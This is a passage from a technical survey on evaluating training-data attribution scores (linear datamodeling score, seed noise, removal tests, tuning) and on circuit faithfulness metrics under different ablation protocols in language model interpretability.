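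Here $g$ is the sum of scores, $\sigma_g$ is its standard deviation and $\rho$ is the correlation without seed noise. Vary and colleagues derived this for Pearson's correlation, not Spearman's. Their median noise ratios for three datasets imply the following factors:

| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
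| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 (articles), GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The factors are illustrative because $\lambda$ varies between queries. The seed probably matters less for the two language models because they all started from the same pretrained weights, while the image networks started from random weights.

On a typical CIFAR-10 query with five seeds, even perfect attribution scores would get a correlation of about 0.77. TRAK's 0.355 would be roughly 0.46 without the noise. Using more subsets would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the correlation that noise has lowered. Linear datamodeling scores from papers that use different numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable.

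The noise is less of a problem when comparing methods within one study. For any one query, it lowers every method's correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. It can still change their ranking by average correlation across queries, because queries with little noise count for more.

The ratio also limits what attribution to training data can explain. At $\lambda = 3.43$, the seed causes 77% of the variance between single networks trained on different random halves, and even perfect attribution scores would leave that share unexplained.

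### Getting the same score from fewer models

Networks trained on the same subset differ only because of the seed, so two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise variance. Vary and colleagues subtract the estimate, $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, from the observed variance of the averaged outputs:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(g, \bar f)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(g)\left(\text{Var}(\bar f) - \hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2 / R\right)}}$$

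Without this correction, a tester with a fixed number of training runs must choose between more seeds, which reduce noise, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. The best balance gives an error bound that shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of eight.

The formula $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$ converts $\rho$ back to the usual rank correlation, and is exact if the predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The data depart from this distribution on QNLI and WikiText-2, but the average discrepancy across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of models was still below 0.006.

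Vary and colleagues estimated the standard five-seed score using two seeds per subset, which needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrained models for the same accuracy on the three datasets. As a safeguard, the version that removes the noise altogether never lowers the variance of the outputs by more than three quarters, so some shrinkage remains on queries where $\lambda/R$ is above 3.

The number of subsets causes a separate bias, because Spearman's correlation comes out slightly too close to zero in small samples. An old formula by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding removes the bias with the help of Kendall's correlation $\hat\tau$:

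$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(m+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{m-2}$$

In the example with four subsets, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so $\hat\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The corrected value is $(5 \times 0.8 - 3 \times 0.67)/2 = 1$. The correction is no use on a single query because it removes the bias but not the random error, which becomes small only after averaging over many queries.

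TRAK's corrected score, averaged over 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries, had a typical error of 3.2% with four subsets, measured against the score from 300 subsets. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. The researchers averaged 40 seeds per subset, so four subsets still required training 160 networks, but the gains were similar with five seeds. The correction helps little with 100 subsets, because the bias is then only about 1% for a score of about 0.35.

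### Small errors on thousands of examples

LDS adds up scores over half the training set, so small errors can swamp a few large, correct scores. Suppose 50 training images each raise the output by 1 and the other 49,950 have no effect. An attribution method gives the 50 images exactly 1 and gives the rest random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. It has found all the important images, with a wide gap between them and the others. But its correlation with the true outputs is only

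$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{50 + 49{,}950 \times 0.1^2}} \approx 0.30$$

Moving every score towards zero by 0.5 would remove almost all the errors and raise the correlation to about 1. TRAK shrinks its scores this way in its last step. Park and colleagues choose the size of the shift, called the threshold, by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest LDS.

This property of LDS makes sense for predicting the effect of a large change to the dataset, but it is much less relevant to someone who wants to see the ten most influential photographs.

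### Examples that depend on one another

The sum in step 3 assumes that each training example adds a fixed amount, whatever else is in the subset. Most attribution methods make the same assumption. Shapley values and linear datamodels make it by definition, and influence functions make it because they extrapolate from tiny changes in each example's weight.

Near-duplicate photographs A and B can form an either-or model, in which training on either one is enough to get a query right. As before, their leave-one-out scores are (0, 0) and their Shapley scores are (½, ½). If a random subset includes each photograph with probability ½, the Shapley scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the outputs, while the leave-one-out scores predict the same output for every subset. Scores that describe an example's average effect across subsets therefore do better on LDS, even though leave-one-out correctly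 predicts that deleting A alone changes nothing.

With five near-duplicate photographs in the training set, only about one random half in 32 leaves out all five. The output is the same for the other halves, so LDS hardly tests the attribution scores of these five, even though deleting them all would change the prediction.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the sum with a function that can represent such dependence:

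$$g(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{K} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the subset includes group $j$ of the training data and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the number of groups. If an effect on a query depends on four groups all being present, the single product $z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4$ describes it exactly. With 24 groups, a general formula with a separate term for every combination would have almost 17 million terms. The function above would have only $48K$ parameters, and $K$ can often be small.

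An experiment tested the idea on three-step arithmetic problems, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to a starting number. Some of the 24 training groups taught the same step and could replace one another, while groups that taught different steps were useful only together. One version of the method, which arranges the parameters in a chain, had 89% lower prediction error than a linear datamodel.

They designed that task to have strong interactions. The gain was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results for new subsets and the function above explained 67%.

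The linear fit by Ilyas and colleagues was nearly perfect, partly because random halves of a large dataset are so similar. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of dogs, and a random half of the training set contains 2,500 of them, give or take about 34. Almost any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over such a narrow range. Random halves can differ much more when the data is divided into 24 large groups, because half of the groups can lack every example that teaches one step.

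### Removing the top-ranked examples

Another common test removes the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for one query, retrains, and measures how much the output changes. The tests differ in what they check and in how many models they need:

| Test | Training examples removed | What it checks | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One | A single score | Often thousands per example |
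| LDS | A random half | Differences between all the scores | One set for all queries and methods |
| Top-example removal | The $k$ highest-scoring for one query | The top of the ranking | A new set for each query, method and $k$ |

Top-example removal also tests the sign of the scores, which LDS does not, because removing examples that support a prediction should weaken it.

In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, datamodels predicted the effects of targeted removals well, which a method might fail to do even if it predicts the effects of random halves. For each test image, they used five different rules to choose sets of 10 to 1,280 training images to remove. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. These figures pool small and large removals, and large ones have larger effects, so the agreement for sets of the same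 size could be weaker.

They also used datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the network misclassify a test image. They removed the 10 top-ranked images, then 20, then 40 and so on, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero. Removing some 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the 300 test images they tried. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best competing method had to remove over 600 to reach the same share. New networks trained without the estimated sets misclassified the test image in over 90% of cases.

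Park and colleagues ran removal tests on CLIP models, which match images to captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between an image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs that CLIP itself rated most similar lowered it by 0.11. Removing pairs chosen by TracIn, which adds up the agreement between gradients at several points during training, had no significant effect. The tests used 100 image–caption pairs with ten training runs per pair, so testing one method at one value of $k$ required 1,000 models, twice as many as a full LDS evaluation requires.

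Removing texts and retraining also exposed a problem with human-labelled answers. In a benchmark called FTRACE-TREX, a language model learns facts from short texts, and annotations record which texts express which fact. BM25, a standard word-matching search algorithm, found the annotated texts much better than TRAK did (0.77 against 0.42 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect). But when Park and colleagues removed texts and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without the texts TRAK had chosen, 10% without BM25's and 12% without the annotated ones. The annotations show where a fact appears, but the model may have learned it elsewhere, by combining other facts or from sentence patterns. For example, it could use a text about Bulgarians to work out that people from Korea are Korean.

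### Tuning and averaging

Most attribution methods have settings that users must choose, and the choice can matter more than the method. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several methods on three combinations of dataset and model, using 50 retrained models to compute LDS. Influence functions need the inverse of the matrix $H$, and in practice users add a small constant $\mu$ to its diagonal to keep the inverse stable. Raising $\mu$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions.

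The best settings also varied between datasets. Gradients from the fifth pass through the training data worked best for handwritten digits but did poorly on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. Gradients from a more fully trained model sometimes gave a lower LDS, and the researchers could not explain why.

TRAK's LDS had sometimes fallen when its gradients kept more dimensions, even though less compression should mean less error. This happened because TRAK uses $\mu = 0$ by default, and the matrix it inverts is less stable in higher dimensions. With a well-chosen $\mu$, keeping more dimensions improved the score.

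Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly use the settings from the papers that introduced each method. A new method that its developers have tuned for the dataset can therefore beat older ones partly because nobody tuned those. Tuning by LDS itself is expensive, since it requires retraining, so they propose a way to choose $\mu$ from a single trained model. For each candidate value, they compute

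$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \nabla f^\top (A + \mu I)^{-k} A\, \nabla f$$

where $\nabla f$ is the query's gradient, $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is an approximation of $H$ built from the training gradients. The value of $\xi$ is between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 when $\mu$ is so large that it swamps $A$. They choose the $\mu$ for which $\xi$ averages 0.5 over a set of test examples. The threshold comes from experiments and not from the theory, but 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well. In six settings, the chosen $\mu$ generally gave a much better LDS than $\mu = 0$, and often came close to the best.

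Averaging scores over several trained models also raises LDS. Random variation in the attribution scores lowers the correlation, as seed noise in the outputs does, multiplying it by roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + c/E}$, where $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores and $E$ is the number of sets of scores averaged. If $c$ is 1, averaging ten sets instead of using one raises this factor from 0.71 to 0.95, so a gain of a third could come from extra computation alone. Vary and colleagues used this relationship to predict the LDS of large ensembles, usually from two sets of scores, and their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values.

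### When a less principled method scores better

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the network predicts the noise added to an image, and the loss compares this prediction with the actual noise. The natural way to apply TRAK is to use the gradient of that loss. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* that other gradients worked better, although they had no theoretical reason to use them.

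For example, they replaced the loss with the squared size of the predicted noise, which ignores the actual noise. On CIFAR-2, this raised LDS from 0.22 to 0.32 for held-out images and from 0.15 to 0.24 for generated ones. But using only the largest entry of the predicted noise gave about the same LDS as the original loss. They called the modified method D-TRAK and report that it also did better when they removed the top-ranked examples, so the gain is not specific to LDS.

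In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) identified the approximation of $H$ as a weak point in earlier methods. The usual approximation is exact only under a condition that diffusion models are unlikely to meet. They used one that requires only that the network's output be roughly linear in its parameters, and they report better results than previous methods on both LDS and top-example removal, without tuning each method separately. The substitute gradients in D-TRAK may therefore have worked by partly cancelling the error from the usual approximation.

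An attribution method can get a good LDS without access to the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a method that uses only the images. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, its LDS was 0.06 below D-TRAK's for held-out images and 0.03 below for generated ones. Such a method can score well because LDS measures the average result of retraining, and training images that resemble the query probably matter to almost any network. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected anything specific to the model in question.

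### The size of the models tested

With the usual settings, LDS takes 500 training runs on half the data, or about as much computation as 250 full runs. Even 32 subsets with two seeds each would take as much computation as 32 full runs. Some tests, such as checking whether the scores reveal mislabelled examples, need less computation, but Park and colleagues caution that the results may depend too much on the task.

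Researchers have therefore mostly computed LDS on small models. Park and colleagues used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on ImageNet and BERT on QNLI. The largest language model Vary and colleagues used was GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which they fine-tuned on random halves of a set of 4,656 passages. Zheng and colleagues included Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, but trained only a small set of added weights on a collection of artworks.

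The tests on BERT, GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion used the same pretrained weights in every run and varied only the fine-tuning data. A good LDS in these tests supports claims about the influence of the fine-tuning examples, but not about the influence of the pretraining data, which probably shaped most of what these models can do.

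## Scoring components and circuits by ablation

Testing scores for a model's components takes much less computation than testing scores for its training examples, because it requires no retraining. The tester overwrites some components' activations during a run and records the output, so an ablation takes about as long as an ordinary run.

The closest counterpart of LDS is the test that Shah, Ilyas and Madry introduced in 2024 with COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR applies the datamodel method to model components, such as attention heads or the filters of an image network. For a given input, it fits a linear function that predicts the model's output from which components are ablated, and the coefficients are the attribution scores. The test is to ablate new random subsets of components and compute the correlation between the predicted and measured outputs.

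This test works for any method that scores components. Since the model is fixed, seed noise doesn't lower the correlation. But a tester can't remove half of the components, the way LDS removes half of the training examples, because most networks would stop working. The removed subsets have to be small, and removing small subsets provides little information about components that can replace one another. If each component has a 5% chance of removal, both members of such a pair are missing in only one subset in 400.

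Researchers can also attribute a behaviour to a circuit, a small set of components and connections that supposedly carry it out, instead of scoring every component. They usually test the circuit by replacing everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives.

### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

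Testers score a circuit $C$ in four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a measure of performance $m$. Here it is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run the intact model $M$ and average $m$ over the prompts.
3. Run the model again with a replacement value in place of every activation outside the circuit. The components in the circuit still compute their own activations, from whatever they now receive.
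4. Replace the circuit's activations as well, which gives the score of the empty circuit $\varnothing$.

The result is the share of the gap between the empty circuit and the intact model that the circuit closes:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Circuit researchers call this number faithfulness, although it is only one kind of evidence for faithfulness in the broader sense. Here is an invented example, in which the tester sets the replaced activations either to their average or to zero:

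| | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Circuit | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Faithfulness | 1.9 / 2.5 = 0.76 | 1.5 / 3.3 = 0.45 |
| Circuit divided by intact model | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The circuit, the model and the prompts are the same in both columns.

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's, without subtracting an empty-circuit score. The model's was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The last row of the table uses the same kind of ratio. It is close to the normalized score there, but it can be much higher if a lot of the behaviour survives without any circuit. If the empty circuit had scored 2.0 under mean ablation, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the normalized score would be 0.40.

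This can easily happen, because the "empty" circuit often contains a large part of the model. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and kept all the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

Papers still differ in how they ablate neurons and calculate the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalized formula with mean ablation. About 200 neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B were enough for a nearly perfect score on choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses zero ablation and divides the probability of the correct word with the circuit alone by its probability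 in the intact model. One circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.95. The two results are not comparable, and the second would be easier to interpret alongside the score with no neurons.

### What to put in place of an activation

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant, and setting the activation to zero removes that constant too. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

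Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps information they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Averages over the original prompts would also have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of the task.

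Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation with the one from a run on another prompt, the donor. The replacement is a value the model really produces, but it also contains information about the donor, so it can push the output towards the donor's answer instead of just removing the evidence for the right one.

Suppose a component outputs 2 for singular subjects and −2 for plural ones, and a later component uses only the absolute value, as a signal that the sentence has a subject. Resampling preserves this signal because the absolute value is always 2. But if half the reference prompts are singular, mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the component never produces, and the signal disappears. Mean ablation therefore preserves shared information only if later components use it in a roughly linear way.

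A fourth option is optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. It replaces the activation with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\big(f(x;\, a)\big)\right]$$

Here $f(x; a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when the component's activation is fixed at $a$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$ on the prompts used to find $a^*$. The remaining damage is therefore better evidence that the component's variation matters. The method has a drawback when a tester uses it on everything outside a circuit, because thousands of well-chosen constants can contribute to the answer. For example, if "are" is correct for 70% of the prompts, the constants can shift the output towards "are".

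### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the task to fail. The drop was small because other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but did not test this.

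A backup resembles the either-or models from the first section, except that it may be inactive in a normal run. Suppose head A produces a logit difference of 3.0, and head B produces nothing unless A is missing:

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| A | 2.85 |
| B | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 |

Ablating A alone gives it a score of only 0.15, although A produces the entire effect in the intact model. The circuit test can make the opposite error and overrate a circuit. If someone proposes the circuit {B}, the tester ablates A, and the circuit keeps 95% of the performance because the ablation causes B to take over A's role.

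Measuring a head's direct effect avoids the first problem. Wang and colleagues did this with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct route to the logits. The other heads still receive the original output, so no backup head starts to compensate. This gives the right answer for A in the example, but it leaves out any effect that a head has through other heads.

### Completeness and minimality

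Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit leaves out a backup or a parallel path. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one, a circuit with just one copy gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness criterion. Let $F$ be the average logit difference. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way when the tester removes any set $K$ of the circuit's components from both, so the incompleteness score

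$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small for every $K$. With two copies, taking the whole circuit as $K$ reveals the problem. Nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still does the task with the other copy.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and sets from a greedy search for the worst case. The first two kinds had only small incompleteness scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The researchers do not know why most of these sets matter.

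A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name, was about as faithful as the full one. The two differed only on the completeness tests that used random sets and whole groups of heads, and both did badly on the test that used greedy search.

Arora and colleagues use the word completeness for something narrower. They ablate the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model intact, and compute

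$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where 0 is the best value. If the model without the circuit scored 0.8 in the invented example with mean ablation, completeness would be (0.8 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.12. The numerator is the earlier criterion for a single set, $K = C$. It can miss a backup that depends on other parts of the circuit. Suppose head A and its backup B both need information from head D, and the circuit is {A, D}. Removing the whole circuit also disables B, so completeness is a perfect 0. Removing only A leaves B working in the model, but not in the circuit.

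The third criterion, minimality, checks for components that don't belong. For each component $v$, the tester looks for a set $K$ of the circuit's other components such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because a mechanism with a duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is removed. Every head in the circuit by Wang and colleagues passed the minimality test with a difference of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a low threshold, and the researchers picked a favourable $K$ for each head, so the test rules out heads that never matter but not heads that matter very little.

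### How much the score depends on the protocol

The first systematic study of these choices, after a narrower comparison by Zhang and Nanda, came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six decisions that a tester has to make:

- the size of the units, for instance whole heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere, on one connection, or along one path through the network
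- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at all word positions or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared the protocols of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

They then retested the circuit by Wang and colleagues. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at specific positions. Replacing single connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Resampling mostly gave lower scores than averaging, as did ablating at every position rather than at specific ones. Depending on the combination, the score could go above 100% or below 0%. The researchers were most concerned about ablating single connections at specific positions, because this matches how Wang and colleagues defined their circuit and the median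 score was well over 100%.

A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a wider margin over the wrong one than the whole model does. This can happen when the ablation removes components that reduce this margin, as two heads in GPT-2 small do, so a score above 100% doesn't show that the circuit is especially good.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the intact model's. If the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, this gives 4.5/5 = 90%, whereas averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a higher score on the real circuit. Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per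 cent, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of these choices have a right answer. A tester should ablate connections if the circuit is a set of connections, and specific positions if the circuit specifies them. The replacement value usually has no right answer, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer that the program Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

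An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits had used the zero-ablation version as the correct answer, although the methods used resampling or approximated it. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling version as the correct answer and let the methods choose single connections, all three recovered it perfectly. So whether a circuit is correct depends on the type of ablation as well as the prompts. In the example with Mary and John, mean ablation tests what determines which name the model outputs, and zero ablation also tests what makes it output a name at all.

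### Connections or whole components

A circuit made of selected connections can score much better if the tester also keeps other connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two evaluations on the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The paper reports that source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

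The number of extra connections can be large. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 30 listed connections in the known circuit of one small model, and 587 after adding every outgoing connection of the circuit's components. The larger set was correct here because the benchmark had defined its circuit by components. But it is a mistake to find a circuit of 30 connections, test all 587, and report the result as if only the 30 had been tested.

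Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They tested five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on continuing a repeated sequence, where the model should output "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They chose the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. Running a circuit discovery method three times for each model and word set produced 75 circuits, and those for common and rare words had visibly different connections.

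Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the activations were interchangeable too. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that the discovery method picks one of many equivalent circuits, so a high score for one circuit doesn't rule out others. They did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

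### Scores over many circuit sizes

A single faithfulness score also depends on the circuit's size, since the whole model is always perfectly faithful to itself. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) therefore tests discovery methods at a range of circuit sizes. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve much like an insertion curve, with components or connections in place of pixels. One metric is the area under this curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better.

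Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0 at four equally spaced sizes. The average faithfulness is 0.90, and the average distance from 1 is 0.20. If the third circuit scored 1.6 instead, the average faithfulness would improve to 1.00, but the average distance would worsen to 0.30. Average faithfulness suits someone who wants to find the components that help with a task, while average distance suits someone who wants to reproduce the model, including the components that hurt its performance.

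According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the best method on average in MIB was a version of EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. Arora and colleagues report that a newer method, RelP, did better. RelP needs only one backward pass through the network because it treats the nonlinear steps as linear when computing the gradient. A shared protocol makes such comparisons possible, but the objection by Miller and colleagues still applies because the benchmark requires a choice of replacement value.

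### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when they replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over the training data. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

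They compare this test with causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two conditions:

1. If an explanation treats two activations as having the same meaning, exchanging them should not harm performance.
2. If an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the tester should be able to replace its activation with *any* value that occurs on the training data.

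Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The first condition holds for some tasks but not all. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second condition because it uses only one replacement value. In early experiments, the full condition was much harder to meet.

They still think mean ablation loses little. An unfamiliar average matters only if the circuit depends on a component outside it, and they argue that it should then harm performance much more often than help, making the circuit look worse than it is. They also removed each circuit from an otherwise intact model, and performance collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient under this kind of ablation.

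The argument is reasonable for a single circuit proposed in advance. It is weaker here because optimization selected each circuit for low loss under mean ablation, and could have found the rare cases in which the averages help. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final logits to reduce the loss, and they are unsure whether this is sound in general.

Their objection to resampling is more convincing. One task requires the model to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name but differ in the variable's type. If the replacement activations come from the other prompt in the pair, they still contain the name, so a circuit can score well without the part that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name because the name varies over the training data. In early experiments, resampling within pairs made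 it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfying as explanations.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

The score's value changes with the protocol, but this might not matter for choosing between circuits if the better one still scores higher. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does. They always compared two circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

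They gave each circuit two scores. The first, $F$, is faithfulness, for which they mainly used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The second, $Q$, is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes. Of two circuits, they call the one with the higher $Q$ the better circuit $B$ and the other the worse circuit $W$. A misranking is a pair with

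$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They computed $Q$ under resampling in every case and varied the replacement value for $F$. Misranking rates count ties in the total but not as misrankings.

In the first experiment, they replaced between one component and 75% of the components in known circuits with others from the same model. The circuits came from four tasks with published circuits and from ten small models in InterpBench, a benchmark whose models each contain a known mechanism. Resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on InterpBench.

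Other replacement values often made this much worse. Greater-Than is a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. Its misranking rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, so picking a circuit by its score was no better than tossing a coin. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had a $Q$ that was lower by 25.5 percentage points on average. (For this task only, $Q$ counts any later year as correct, whether or not it matches the model's answer.)

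Zero ablation can rank circuits more accurately than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared edited circuits with Wang and colleagues' original circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%. This is also a problem for Gao and colleagues' defence of mean ablation. Even if average activations that are unfamiliar to the model nearly always lower a circuit's score, they can lower the better circuit's score more than the worse one's.

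The second experiment used circuits from four automatic discovery methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same method and task. Here are the misranking rates for the four published tasks, in per cent:

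| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ under resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

The rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are higher than for the edited circuits, but the typical loss is small (last column). Each $Q$ comes from 100 prompts with three donors each, so when each prompt has one answer, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. These pairs had no minimum difference in $Q$, so some of the misrankings probably reflect chance differences between circuits that are about equally good, though chance can't explain the losses of 25 points in the first experiment.

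Changing the metric made little difference. Under resampling, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the discovered pairs, compared with 17.6% for probability differences and 16.4% for logit differences. In many pairs, all three metrics scored the worse circuit higher.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute something different than in the intact model. A circuit can score higher because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it describes the intact model less well. The backup head B is an extreme case because it works only in the altered context.

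To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. In each pair, the circuits differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points, and the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's activations on some connections outside the circuits and recomputed faithfulness. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ten at each of five sizes. A selection counted as a success only if it put the two circuits in the right order on both sets of prompts.

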